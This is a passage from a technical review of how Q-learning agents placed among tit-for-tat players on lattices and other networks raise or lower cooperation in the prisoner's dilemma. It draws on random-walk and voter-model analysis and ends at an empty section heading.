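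The two set-ups differ in what a learner observes. Zhao and colleagues' learners count the cooperators among their four neighbours and themselves, which gives six states instead of ten. The state "three cooperators" doesn't distinguish a learner that cooperated along with two neighbours from one that defected while three neighbours cooperated.

The payoffs also differ, because Zhao and colleagues use the average per neighbour instead of the total. Dividing every payoff by four doesn't change which move is better, but it makes the random starting Q-values larger relative to the rewards. Either difference might explain the gap.

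Sheng and colleagues tested only one kind of network and one learning algorithm. The closest follow-ups, including the one by Zhao and colleagues, have overlapping authors, so they are useful as variations on the model but not as independent replications.

### Why clusters of cooperators don't explain it

On a lattice, the obvious candidate is network reciprocity, but Sheng and colleagues reject it after looking at maps of who cooperates where.

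When all the agents on the lattice play tit-for-tat, cooperators and defectors form several large blocks. The blocks keep changing shape, but on average about half the agents cooperate. When all the agents are Q-learners, most defect and the cooperators form no obvious clusters. When half the agents are Q-learners and half play tit-for-tat, many more cooperate than in either of the other cases, but the pattern resembles the learners-only one, with no obvious blocks.

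Judging clusters by eye is a weak test when 86% of agents cooperate, because even cooperators scattered at random would each have 3.4 cooperating neighbours on average. A better test would be to check whether the observed average is higher.

A more basic reason to accept the conclusion is that the usual form of network reciprocity requires agents to copy neighbours because they earn more, and no agent in this model does that. The lattice still matters because it keeps the same agents together every round and limits how many reciprocators a learner can have as neighbours.

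### Three kinds of pair

Sheng and colleagues explain the result by which kinds of agent meet. When equal numbers of learners and tit-for-tat players are placed at random, a quarter of the links join two learners, a quarter join two tit-for-tat players, and half join one of each.

Two learners playing each other mostly learn to defect. A learner that defects against another learner isn't punished promptly or predictably, because the other's response depends on a Q-table that is still changing. Ku and colleagues found the same tendency in populations made up only of learners. On lattices with three or four neighbours per agent, the average learner preferred defection in every state. Some learners still preferred cooperation, which is why the level of cooperation stays well above 0.

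Two tit-for-tat players only copy each other's moves, including moves copied from other neighbours. They can spread cooperation or defection, but they don't tend to increase either one.

The increase in cooperation begins between learners and their tit-for-tat neighbours. When a learner defects, these neighbours defect in return, so it learns that cooperating earns more over time. Once it cooperates steadily, they copy its cooperation more often, and other tit-for-tat players then copy them.

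If this explanation is correct, learners should cooperate less among agents who never retaliate. Zhao and colleagues found this in simulations that mixed learners with agents who cooperate if at least a certain number of their four neighbours cooperated in the previous round. When that number is zero, these agents always cooperate. Learners cooperated less among them than in a population of only learners, and their cooperation fell further as the share of unconditional cooperators grew.

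Sheng and colleagues also measured cooperation separately for each kind of pair. Cooperation reached the same level in mixed pairs as between tit-for-tat players, but a lower level between learners. This is what one would expect if cooperation starts in mixed pairs and spreads through the tit-for-tat players but doesn't get far among learners. It also explains why a smaller share of learners works better, because fewer pairs then consist of two learners.

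Most of the increase must in fact be indirect when learners are rare. If 5% of the agents are learners, placed at random, about 81% of the tit-for-tat players have no learner among their four neighbours. Suppose all the learners and all their tit-for-tat neighbours cooperated all the time, while everybody else stayed at one half. The cooperation level would then be only about 0.61. To get close to 1, cooperation has to reach agents who never play against a learner. (How far and how fast it can travel is a question about copying on networks, and a later section takes it up.)

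This spread depends on the reciprocators being easy to influence. A single cooperating neighbour can make a copying tit-for-tat player switch to cooperation, whereas Zhao and colleagues' agents with a threshold of three need three cooperating neighbours at once. A population made up only of these threshold-three agents ends up all defecting from a random start.

Adding learners to threshold agents produced a fair amount of cooperation, but the best mixture was about 30% threshold agents and 70% learners. When threshold agents made up more than about 40%, too many of them were surrounded by other threshold agents, and the learners defected more as well. When r was above about 0.18, the whole population defected, with or without threshold agents. So a small minority of learners couldn't raise cooperation among these stricter reciprocators, though a majority could.

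### What the Q-values show

For each state, Sheng and colleagues subtracted each learner's Q-value for defecting from its Q-value for cooperating and averaged the difference over the learners. A positive result means the average learner prefers to cooperate in that state.

With learners only, the averages rise and fall for a while and end up negative in all ten states. They are lowest, at about −4, when all four neighbours have just defected.

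In the half-and-half population, the average differences start near zero, and clear preferences take about ten thousand rounds to form. The average difference ends up above 15 in favour of cooperating after four neighbours have cooperated, and below −15 after four have defected. In all the states between, the average learner prefers to cooperate, and this preference is stronger when more neighbours have just cooperated.

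The average learner is therefore much more forgiving than the tit-for-tat players around it. It prefers to cooperate even if only one of its four neighbours cooperated in the last round, while a copying tit-for-tat player in the same position cooperates with a probability of only one in four.

If each neighbour cooperated independently half the time, all four would defect in only one round in sixteen, and an agent with the average learner's preferences would cooperate about 94% of the time. Such a steady bias toward cooperation can shift a whole population of tit-for-tat players.

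Sheng and colleagues then sorted the learners by their number of tit-for-tat neighbours, in a population where a quarter of the agents played tit-for-tat. Learners with no such neighbour preferred defection in every state. Those with one began to choose cooperation. Those with two or more preferred cooperation in every state, even the one where all four neighbours had just defected. The next section explains why two should be enough, based on how much a learner gains by defecting and how much retaliation follows.

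The finding fits the overall results well. With random placement, the share of learners with at least two tit-for-tat neighbours is 26% when tit-for-tat players make up a quarter of the population, 69% when they make up half, and 97% when they make up 80%. Cooperation gets close to 1 at about 80% tit-for-tat players.

But the two sets of Q-values are not fully consistent. Suppose that in the half-and-half mix, too, all learners with two or more tit-for-tat neighbours preferred to cooperate after four defections. The other 31% of learners would then need an average difference below −48 for the overall average to be under −15. With these payoffs, Q-values must lie between −4 and 44, so the difference can't be below −48.

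A learner's preference after all four neighbours defect must therefore depend on the mix of players across the whole population as well as on its own neighbours. This may be because a learner in a mostly cooperative population rarely sees four defections, so it gets little practice in that state. If so, its preference in that state has little effect on the cooperation level.

The size of the differences is also a poor measure of how much a learner gains by cooperating, although their sign does show what it will do. If all four neighbours responded to a defection by defecting for one round, the learner would lose 4.4. A gap of 15 is far more than it would normally lose from one defection. Slow learning about the less-used move is a likely cause. The value of cooperating can climb past 20 while the value of defecting, which the learner has hardly tried in that state, is still near its low starting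 point.

### Agents that switch between the rules

Sheng and colleagues also ran two versions in which agents change roles. In *probabilistic mixing*, each agent randomly chooses each round whether to play tit-for-tat or follow its Q-table. At r = 0.1, cooperation becomes almost complete across a wide range of probabilities of choosing tit-for-tat.

The explanation by pairs also accounts for this. Under structural mixing, two neighbouring learners remain learners for the whole run and can keep defecting against each other. Under probabilistic mixing, at least one of them soon plays tit-for-tat, so mutual defection has little time to become established. If agents play tit-for-tat in a quarter of rounds, two neighbours both act as learners in 56% of rounds, but the chance that they do so ten rounds in a row is only 0.3%.

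When r is larger, agents have to play tit-for-tat more of the time to reach a decent level of cooperation. Defecting against four neighbours gains an agent 0.4 in the current round at r = 0.1, but 2 at r = 0.5. According to Sheng and colleagues, more tit-for-tat helps because two learners then meet less often, while learners still sometimes meet tit-for-tat players.

In *adaptive mixing*, agents switch between Q-learning and tit-for-tat in response to changes in their payoffs. Cooperation approaches 1 after about ten thousand rounds, and agents cooperate about equally often under either rule. They also use the two rules about equally often, though Q-learning is slightly more common for about the first thousand rounds and tit-for-tat is more common after that. Agents spend nearly 90% of the time in the state where all four neighbours have just cooperated. Almost all of them prefer to cooperate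 in that state, but very few do when all four neighbours have just defected.

These results are stronger than those from structural mixing, but they are less relevant to the question of a learning minority. Only structural mixing places a small group of learners among agents that never learn. Under probabilistic mixing, every agent has a Q-table and sometimes plays tit-for-tat. If the probability of playing tit-for-tat is 95%, only one move in twenty comes from a Q-table, but those moves are spread over all ten thousand agents. Under adaptive mixing, Q-learning accounts for about half of the moves.

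### Why cooperation later rises and falls

Almost complete cooperation doesn't last in either of these versions. Under adaptive mixing, cooperation starts to fluctuate after about 100,000 rounds. In one run with probabilistic mixing, defection spread between rounds 43,000 and 50,000. Cooperation was high again by round 53,000, but further swings followed.

Sheng and colleagues trace the swings to agents acting on their Q-tables. When nearly everyone cooperates, an agent that defects while exploring receives 4.4 instead of 4, so some agents start to prefer defection. As conditions around them worsen, nearby agents acting on their Q-tables also start defecting, and patches of defectors form. Agents playing tit-for-tat copy these defections, which lowers the defectors' payoffs further. Eventually cooperation looks better again and the patches shrink, until later exploration restarts the process.

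The Q-values may explain why this takes so long to begin. In a population that played tit-for-tat a quarter of the time, the average preferences were strongest around round 10,000, when the average agent preferred to cooperate if at least two neighbours had just cooperated and to defect otherwise.

Afterwards all the preferences weakened, especially the one for cooperating with four cooperators. Sheng and colleagues interpret this as agents trying defection for its higher reward, and think retaliation kept the preference from disappearing. Exploration might also have contributed by slowly correcting the rarely updated Q-values for defecting. Either way, once the Q-values for cooperating and defecting are close, a few profitable defections can reverse an agent's preference.

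The swings in the overall cooperation level may be partly due to the size of the lattice. With probabilistic mixing and a threshold of three, Zhao and colleagues also saw strong fluctuations on a 100-by-100 lattice, as clusters of defectors grew and shrank. The fluctuations nearly disappeared on a 300-by-300 lattice. The clusters have a typical size, so a larger lattice contains more of them, and their growth and shrinkage average out. If the same is true with tit-for-tat, a larger population would have a steadier cooperation level, but individual agents would still go through periods of defection.

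## When does a learner gain by cooperating with tit-for-tat neighbours?

A learner always gets a higher payoff in the current round by defecting, so cooperating can benefit it only by changing what its neighbours do later. Whether it does depends on how reliably and how soon the neighbours respond to the learner's own moves, and on how much weight the learner gives to later rounds. Published studies give conditions for a learner facing one opponent. The conditions for copying tit-for-tat and the worked examples come from new calculations based on the payoffs and rules already described.

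### One opponent

Suppose a learner plays a single tit-for-tat player. By cooperating in this round, the learner gives up c. In the next round the other player cooperates instead of defecting, which is worth b to the learner, or γb after discounting. Tit-for-tat depends only on the last move, so there are no further effects. Cooperation pays if γb > c, or

c/b < γ.

Established tit-for-tat resists defectors under the same condition, with the probability of another round in place of γ. At r = 0.1 the learner needs γ above 0.091, and at r = 1 it needs γ above 0.5. The learners on the lattice have γ = 0.9, which is high enough in both cases.

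With r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the correct Q-values after a cooperative move are 10 for cooperating again and 9.11 for defecting. After a defection, they are 8.9 for cooperating and 8.01 for defecting. The value of cooperating is higher by 0.89 in both cases, which equals γb − c.

The best reply to tit-for-tat is therefore either always to cooperate or always to defect. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) checks all sixteen deterministic strategies that depend only on the last round, and finds that tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself only in an exceptional case. With the payoffs used here, that case is γ = c/b, where the learner is indifferent. If γ is above c/b and one player has just defected, the learner does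 better to break the cycle of retaliation by cooperating than to continue it.

When payoffs don't separate into a cost and a benefit, a learner's best reply to tit-for-tat can be to alternate between defection and cooperation instead of always doing one or the other. With Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), this is the best reply for a learner with γ between 1/4 and 2/3.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a state consisting only of an agent's own last move gives the agent too little information about its surroundings. But a learner facing a single tit-for-tat player needs no other information, because its last move determines what that player does next.

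Under per-neighbour tit-for-tat, the condition c/b < γ applies on every network. A learner with k such neighbours loses kc by cooperating and gains kb in the next round, when all k cooperate with it, so k cancels. If only m of the k neighbours reciprocate and the others ignore what the learner does, it gains by cooperating only if γbm > kc. On the lattice at r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this means m > 0.4, so one per-neighbour reciprocator is enough.

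### Partners who forgive too much

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after a defection with probability g. A learner's cooperation now raises the chance of a cooperative reply from g to 1, instead of from 0 to 1, so it pays only if

c/b < γ(1 − g).

More generally, if the partner cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and q after the learner defects, the learner gains by cooperating when c/b < γ(p − q). Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the condition without discounting, c/b < p − q. They call p − q the partner's degree of reciprocity. It is zero for a partner that always cooperates or always defects, so a learner has no reason to cooperate with either.

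At r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the learner should defect against any partner whose forgiveness g is above about 0.90. The forgiveness that evolution favours most at r = 0.1 is 1 − c/b, or 0.91, so a learner that found its best reply would defect against the reciprocators that selection produces. At that level, defecting and cooperating give the same payoff in the long run, but the gain from defecting comes before the loss, so any discounting makes defection better.

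The reciprocators would hardly change their behaviour if a learner defected. A partner with g = 0.91 still cooperates 91% of the time with a learner that always defects. Generous reciprocators can therefore keep cooperation high among themselves while the learners become the least cooperative agents in the population.

Errors weaken the incentive in the same way, though usually by less. If a tit-for-tat player makes the opposite of its intended move 1% of the time, its degree of reciprocity falls from 1 to 0.98, and the largest cost-to-benefit ratio at which the learner should cooperate falls from 0.90 to 0.88.

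An older model shows that a learner's behaviour depends on its learning rule as well as its incentives. *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) tests a Bush–Mosteller learner, which becomes more likely to repeat a move that brought a satisfying payoff, against fixed strategies. The learner exploited unconditional cooperators and mostly cooperated with generous tit-for-tat players that forgave a third of defections. It didn't play optimally against ordinary tit-for-tat, even though the incentive to cooperate is stronger there.

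### Copying tit-for-tat on the lattice

Copying tit-for-tat responds much less reliably, since each such neighbour on the lattice copies the learner only one time in four. A cooperative move costs the learner 4r. With m copying neighbours, it produces m/4 extra cooperators in the next round on average, each worth 1 + r. Counting only that round, cooperation pays if

γ(1 + r)m/4 > 4r.

At r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this condition becomes 0.2475m > 0.4, or m > 1.6, so a learner needs at least two tit-for-tat neighbours to gain by cooperating. This agrees with the results Sheng and colleagues got when they sorted learners by their number of tit-for-tat neighbours.

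The learner needs more tit-for-tat neighbours as r increases. Two are enough up to about r = 0.13, three up to 0.20 and four up to 0.29. Above that, even if all four neighbours copy the learner in the next round, their response can't make up for what the learner loses by cooperating. Sorting the learners again at r = 0.15 or r = 0.25 would be a simple test of this explanation.

The inequality doesn't match the results perfectly. According to it, a learner with one copying neighbour should still defect, since cooperating would lose it 0.4 and gain it about 0.25. But Sheng and colleagues found that such learners had already begun to cooperate. Perhaps their learning neighbours, which also respond to cooperation, reward it too. The inequality doesn't include that effect.

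With two copying neighbours, the calculated advantage of cooperating is also small: the learner gains 0.495 and loses 0.4, a net gain of 0.095 per round. If each of the four neighbours cooperates at random half the time, the learner's payoff has a standard deviation of 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each entry depends mostly on its last twenty or so visits, too few to detect a difference of 0.095 reliably. Yet these learners clearly preferred to cooperate, which suggests that they had more to gain than the next-round calculation shows.

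### A lone learner among copiers

Later rounds matter because tit-for-tat players also copy one another. A neighbour may copy the learner's move, a third agent may then copy the neighbour, and the neighbour may copy the move back two rounds after first copying it. With a single learner on the network, one can add up all these delayed effects exactly.

Each of the learner's neighbours got its current move by copying a random neighbour, which had copied a random neighbour of its own one round earlier, and so on. Tracing these copies back in time gives a random walk on the network, which ends when it reaches the learner, the only agent that doesn't copy. If the walk takes n steps, the neighbour is now playing the move that the learner made n rounds ago.

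Now suppose the walk starts at the learner instead, and let fₙ be the probability that it first returns after exactly n steps. Its first step leads to a random neighbour, so a walk that takes n steps from that neighbour to the learner takes n + 1 steps in total. A randomly chosen neighbour is therefore playing the learner's move from n rounds ago with probability fₙ₊₁.

A learner with k neighbours therefore pays kc for a cooperative move and gets back kb · fₙ₊₁ on average n rounds later. The factor k cancels. Discounting each return by γⁿ and adding them up gives the condition

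c/b < γf₂ + γ²f₃ + γ³f₄ + … = F(γ)/γ,

where F(γ) is the sum of γⁿfₙ over all n. It holds for any connected network and whatever the other agents have just done. If c/b is below F(γ)/γ, the learner does best by always cooperating, and if it is above, by always defecting.

On a large ring, F(γ) is 1 − √(1 − γ²). For a complete network of N agents, the right-hand side is γ/[γ + (1 − γ)(N − 1)]. A learner at the centre of a star is every other agent's only neighbour, so they all copy it in the next round and the right-hand side is γ. The table gives the largest c/b at which a lone learner should cooperate.

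| Where the learner is | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Large ring | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Large square lattice | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Complete network, 32 agents | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Complete network, 100 agents | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Outer agent of a 100-agent star | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

At γ = 0.9, a lone learner on the lattice should cooperate up to about r = 0.53, compared with 0.29 when only the next round counts. On the ring, it should cooperate at any r below 1. But on a complete network of 100 agents, it should defect even at r = 0.1, because c/b is then 0.091, which is above the limit of 0.083. Each tit-for-tat player there responds to 99 other agents, so the learner's cooperation is returned too rarely and too late for it to gain by cooperating.

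A learner can gain from cooperating at higher cost-to-benefit ratios when its neighbours have few other agents to copy. The chance of an immediate return, f₂, is the average of 1/degree over the learner's neighbours, and the learner's own degree doesn't appear in the condition. The centre of a 100-agent star and a member of a 100-agent complete network both have 99 neighbours, but at γ = 0.9 the largest ratio the learner should accept is almost eleven times as high in the star.

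Other learners make cooperating less rewarding for a learner, because a trail that reaches one of them ends there. On the complete network of 100 agents, having five learners instead of one lowers a learner's limit from 0.083 to 0.060, if the other four don't react to it. At r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the five learners in the running example would all do best by defecting on this network, but by cooperating on a lattice, where they would usually be far apart.

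Forgiveness has the same effect as impatience in this calculation. If the copiers forgive defections with probability g, each step of the trail multiplies the learner's influence by 1 − g, so γ(1 − g) replaces γ throughout. On the lattice at r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a lone learner should start to exploit the copiers once g exceeds about 0.61. With a single generous opponent, the threshold was 0.90.

### Why patience weakens the effect of the network

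The limit at the centre of a star is fifty times as high as on a complete network of 100 agents when γ = 0.5, but only twice as high when γ = 0.99. A random walk on any finite connected network eventually returns to its start, so the fₙ always add up to 1. The network's structure determines how long the learner's moves take to come back to it, and this delay matters less to a patient learner. As γ approaches 1, the condition on every finite network approaches c < b, which always holds in a prisoner's dilemma of this kind.

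A learner's patience can change which network gives it the stronger incentive to cooperate. At γ = 0.9, the square lattice gives a stronger incentive than the complete network of 32 agents, but at γ = 0.99 the complete network does. On a lattice, many moves return to the learner quickly, but others travel far and take a very long time to return. In the small complete network, a move takes about 31 rounds on average to return, a delay that matters little if the learner discounts each round by 1%.

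If only returns in the next round count and all of a learner's k neighbours also have k neighbours, the learner gains by cooperating when b/c > k/γ. This is close to the evolutionary rule b/c > k, although agents here don't copy more successful neighbours. Counting returns from later rounds lowers the threshold. At γ = 0.9, a lone learner needs b/c above 1.6 on the ring, 2.9 on the lattice and 12 on the complete network of 100 agents, while the evolutionary thresholds are 2, 4 and 99.

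### Do learners find the profitable policy?

A learner may have good reason to cooperate but fail to discover it. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) called it an open question whether cooperation emerges when a learner faces fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Earlier work had given some evidence that it can. In *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, a learner that modelled its opponent with a small neural network played against a fixed tit-for-tat player and, after a ten-game learning period, cooperated completely for at least a hundred more games. When two such learners played each other, they ended in complete mutual defection.

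A Q-learner can take much longer. Suppose that, at r = 0.1 and the usual settings, it has fallen into alternating between C and D against one tit-for-tat player. Its Q-value for defecting after a cooperative move is about 5.3. Its Q-value for cooperating again would settle at about 5.8 with enough tries, but suppose it is still 0.5. The learner cooperates twice in a row only through exploration, about once in 400 rounds, and each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way to 5.8. It therefore needs about 23 tries, or roughly 9,000 rounds, to learn that steady cooperation is better. Such delays may partly explain why the lattice learners took about ten thousand rounds to form clear preferences.

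Most of the research concerns two learners that each remember both players' last moves. Three strategies can then be stable when both learners use them: always defect, win-stay lose-shift, and Grim, which cooperates only after both players have cooperated. Always defect is stable at any γ. Geng and colleagues give the conditions as γ > c/b for Grim and γ > c/(b − c) for win-stay lose-shift. The threshold for win-stay lose-shift equals r, which is barely stricter than the r/(1 + r) needed against tit-for-tat.

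Two learners can have nearly as good a reason to cooperate as one learner facing a tit-for-tat player. But each learner could also settle on defection in response to the other's defection. A tit-for-tat player can't do this because its strategy is fixed, so it responds to cooperation with cooperation in round one million just as it does in round one.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, measured how often two learners reach win-stay, lose-shift rather than one of the other two strategies. They used Expected SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but values the next state by averaging over the agent's possible moves there, including exploratory ones, weighted by their probability. They first removed all randomness from learning by replacing each learner's updates with the average update. With γ = 0.99, at most 40–50% of random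 starting tables led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only when the learning and exploration rates were below about 0.1.

When they put the randomness back, the share rose to over 80%. Chance runs of experience push learners out of all three equilibria, but apparently less often out of win-stay, lose-shift. This took on the order of a million rounds with ordinary learning, which updates after every round, and about a hundred thousand with learning from batches of a few thousand rounds. Geng and colleagues likewise found that learners escape mutual defection in the stag hunt faster with smaller batches, which make updates noisier.

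The finding that two ordinary Q-learners cooperate most at a low learning rate α and a high γ comes from Ding and colleagues, who mapped the outcomes at r = 0.2. Cooperation disappeared at a high α and a low γ, but some survived when both were low. They derived two boundaries for the region of high cooperation:

γ = ½[√(5 + 2r + r²) − (1 + r)] and α = r/(1 + r − γ²).

The first marks the point where a player who has just been exploited gains as much by retaliating as by tolerating it. The second marks the point where a single unexpected defection from a tolerant partner is enough to make an exploiter change its preferred move. At r = 0.2, γ must be above 0.57, and at γ = 0.9, α must be below 0.51. Near the boundary, one learner often kept cooperating while the other alternated between exploiting it and cooperating. Ding and colleagues suggest that such tolerance is an early sign that cooperation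 is about to break down.

At r = 0.1 the same formulas give γ > 0.59 and, at γ = 0.9, α < 0.34. The lattice learners, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, are well inside these limits, so they are not bound to defect against each other. Yet a lattice of learners alone reaches a cooperation level of only 0.29, probably because each learner has to make one move against all four neighbours and sees only how many of them cooperated. It can't punish one defector without punishing the other three neighbours, and it can't tell whose behaviour it has changed.

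### Exploration, memory and false cooperation

Studies disagree about whether exploration helps cooperation, partly because their learners remember different amounts. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), an agent that remembers the last round plays against itself. At a discount factor of γ = 0.6, lower learning and exploration rates made cooperation more likely, and deep Q-learning behaved similarly. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports the opposite for learners that remember nothing. With the exploration rate cut from 0.1 to 0.00001, or the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005, these learners cooperated only when the payoffs favoured cooperation more strongly.

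Ding and colleagues let two learners with memory (α = 0.1, γ = 0.9) settle, then switched exploration off and compared cooperation before and after. Exploration had raised cooperation when the temptation to defect, r, was small and lowered it when r was larger.

Without memory, a learner can't respond to what the other player did, so it can't discover reciprocity. Any cooperation comes from inaccurate Q-values. Geng and colleagues show how this can happen in a game with no link between rounds. If the learners start with high enough Q-values and explore with a probability below 1 − √(c/b), they can keep cooperating most of the time, even though defection always has a higher payoff. At r = 0.1 that limit is 0.70, far above the exploration rate in any of these simulations.

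The lattice learners' cooperation is probably not mainly of this kind. Their Q-values start between 0 and 1, while full cooperation is worth 40, so they don't begin with the optimism that this effect requires. Their cooperation also increases with the number of tit-for-tat neighbours, as it should if they are responding to a real incentive. A stricter test would stop learning late in a run, force some learners to switch to the other move for a while, and compare what they earn.

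Learners that keep exploring also never settle permanently, so Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, measured how much of the time two Q-learners play cooperative strategies. They predict this by comparing, for each pair of strategies, the better move's advantage in the state where that advantage is smallest. With the payoffs used here and very little exploration, this advantage is γ − r when both players use win-stay, lose-shift and r when both always defect. Cooperation should take up most of the time if γ − r > r, or equivalently γ > 2r.

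Meylahn and Schäfer tested the full formula, including exploration, on 13,680 combinations of settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds each. It separated mostly cooperative from mostly defecting outcomes well, scoring 0.85 to 0.95 on a measure where a perfect score is 1 and always guessing the same outcome scores at most 0.5. At r = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the required γ is about 0.20. But the tests used learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1 and discount factors of at most 0.85, so the lattice settings lie outside the tested range. They left out higher discount factors because learning then fluctuates more and takes longer to reach a steady pattern.

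### Why fixed or slow partners help

Learners that improve their strategy by small steps may also be unable to reach the best policy from their initial strategy. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), such a learner plays against a fixed partner whose strategy is designed to resist extortion. Some of these partners lead the learner to cooperate fully, while others can lead it to either generous tit-for-tat or constant defection, depending on its initial strategy.

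Against plain tit-for-tat, this trap doesn't exist for a learner that responds to its partner's last move. The formulas of Wolfe and Plotkin imply that if the partner's degree of reciprocity is above c/b, cooperating even slightly more always raises the learner's long-run payoff, whatever the learner is currently doing.

When every agent is learning, reciprocity can disappear before the others learn to respond to it. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that all played one another in separate games, where the cost of cooperating (c) was half the benefit to the partner (b). Each agent adjusted its chances of cooperating in the direction that raised its own payoff fastest. When all of them learned at the same speed, the population ended up defecting unconditionally. When their learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 around the same average, the population settled near generous tit-for-tat,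 forgiving defections with a probability close to 1 − c/b.

In both cases the agents first became almost completely unforgiving. When the agents learned at different speeds, the slow learners were still strongly reciprocal at that point, which made cooperation worthwhile for the others. An agent with a fixed tit-for-tat rule is, in effect, a learner with a learning rate of zero, so it can keep cooperation worthwhile indefinitely. Learners can make reciprocators more cooperative only if the reciprocators stay responsive long enough for the learners to find out that cooperation benefits them.

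## How far does the cooperation of a few learners spread?

When learners are rare, most tit-for-tat players on a lattice have no learner as a neighbour, so cooperation can rise substantially only if tit-for-tat players copy it from one another. Physicists and mathematicians have studied this kind of copying since the 1970s as the voter model.

In the voter model, each agent holds one of two opinions and updates by adopting the opinion of a random neighbour. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) begins its account of how populations reach consensus with this model. If the two opinions are cooperation and defection, the rule is the same as copying tit-for-tat, except that voters usually update one at a time, while all the agents in the simulations by Sheng and colleagues update at once.

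A learner whose Q-table favours cooperation in every state is almost a zealot. At an exploration rate of 0.01, it cooperates 99.5% of the time.

The voter model doesn't describe per-neighbour tit-for-tat, in which moves never pass from one link to another.

### Tracing a move back to its source

The random walk used to find a lone learner's incentive also gives the copiers' long-run behaviour. The walk traces a copier's move back from agent to agent and, when there are several learners, stops at the first one it reaches. On a finite connected network it always reaches a learner eventually, so after enough rounds no copier's move traces back to the coin tosses that set the first moves.

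A copier's long-run rate of cooperation is therefore a weighted average of the learners' own rates:

copier's rate = h₁c₁ + h₂c₂ + h₃c₃ + …

Here c₁ is the first learner's long-run rate of cooperation, and h₁ is the probability that the copier's trail ends at that learner. The weights h add up to 1 and depend only on the network and where the learners are in it.

*Opinion Fluctuations and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) uses the same backward tracing for voters among "stubborn" agents, whose opinions are fixed. The extension to learners is a new calculation. It works even though learners react to the copiers around them, because the random choices that pass a learner's move from one copier to the next all come after that move, so they can't have influenced it.

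In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, two ordinary agents stand in a line between two stubborn ones. Each ordinary agent gives the nearer stubborn agent a weight of 2/3 and the other stubborn agent 1/3. If the stubborn agents were learners, one cooperating 99.5% of the time and the other 0.5%, the two copiers between them would cooperate about 67% and 33% of the time.

### One learner is enough, for better or worse

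If a network has only one learner, every trail ends at that learner, so its weight is 1 for every copier. If it cooperates 99.5% of the time, every copier will eventually do the same, whether there are ninety-nine copiers or a million, and regardless of how they started or how the network connects them.

This explains why cooperation in Sheng and colleagues' results jumps from about 0.5 with no learners to nearly 1 with very few. Without learners, the tit-for-tat players only pass on their random first moves.

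It also means that there is no critical number of learners, as there is in some other models. *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (Mobilia, 2012) describes one such model, a variant of the "naming game", which models how groups settle on shared words. The time committed agents need to convert everyone grows exponentially with the population if their share is below a threshold, but only logarithmically if it is above. Copiers don't resist conversion in this way because they have no preference between the two moves.

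For the same reason, a learner that defects lowers everyone's cooperation just as surely. On a complete network of 100 agents with r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a lone learner earns more by defecting. If it finds that policy, the copiers' cooperation eventually falls to 0.005, even if they all started by cooperating.

With several learners, the weights can be very unequal. A learner whose neighbours are all learners has no weight, because any trail would stop at another learner before reaching it. In a five-by-five block of learners on a lattice, the nine in the middle could defect forever without directly affecting any copier, though they could still influence copiers indirectly by changing what the sixteen learners around them do.

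Sheng and colleagues found that copiers cooperated more than learners, most clearly when learners were in the majority. Unequal weights can explain this. If three-quarters of the agents on a lattice are learners placed at random, about 32% of the learners have no copying neighbour, so no copier's trail ends at them. These learners mostly defect. Learners with several copying neighbours cooperate more, and more trails end at them, so the copiers' behaviour reflects that of the more cooperative learners.

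### What happens when learners disagree

*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) studies a population with zealots of both opinions. On a complete network, the ordinary agents' average opinion comes to equal the zealots' average. Four cooperating zealots and one defecting zealot would therefore give an average cooperation level of 0.8 among the ordinary agents.

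The level of cooperation still fluctuates around that average. With one zealot on each side, every level between 0 and 1 is equally likely in a large population. The size of the fluctuations depends on the number of zealots and barely on the number of copiers. If agents update one at a time, the standard deviation is about 0.17 with four cooperating zealots, one defecting zealot and ninety-five copiers. With forty cooperating and ten defecting zealots in a population of a thousand, it is about 0.06, and it would be almost the same in a population of a million.

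Even a lone learner causes swings in cooperation. Every copier's move can be traced back to one of the learner's moves, so in a population of N, each of the learner's moves leads to an average of N − 1 later moves. On a lattice of 10,000 agents, one exploratory defection therefore leads to nearly 10,000 further defections on average. Most exploratory defections lead to very few others, and in almost a third of cases none of the learner's four neighbours copies the defection. But occasionally one grows into a large patch that takes thousands of rounds to disappear. A long-run cooperation level of 0.995 is an average over long stretches of full cooperation and rare episodes of widespread defection.

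Location matters more on some networks than on others. In *Voting and Catalytic Processes with Inhomogeneities*, Mobilia and Georgiev show that on a line, the average opinion changes linearly between two opposing zealots. If one zealot always cooperated and another, twenty places away, always defected, a copier five places from the cooperator would cooperate 75% of the time. On an infinite line, the average beyond each zealot is the same at every distance, because tracing any opinion there back through the agents it was copied from leads to that zealot first.

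Acemoglu and colleagues prove that most ordinary agents have nearly the same average opinion on "highly fluid" networks, where a random walk's position becomes almost independent of its starting point long before the walk reaches a stubborn agent. Five learners on a well-connected network therefore affect nearly all the copiers alike, while on a ring each copier depends only on the nearest learner on either side.

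### How long it takes

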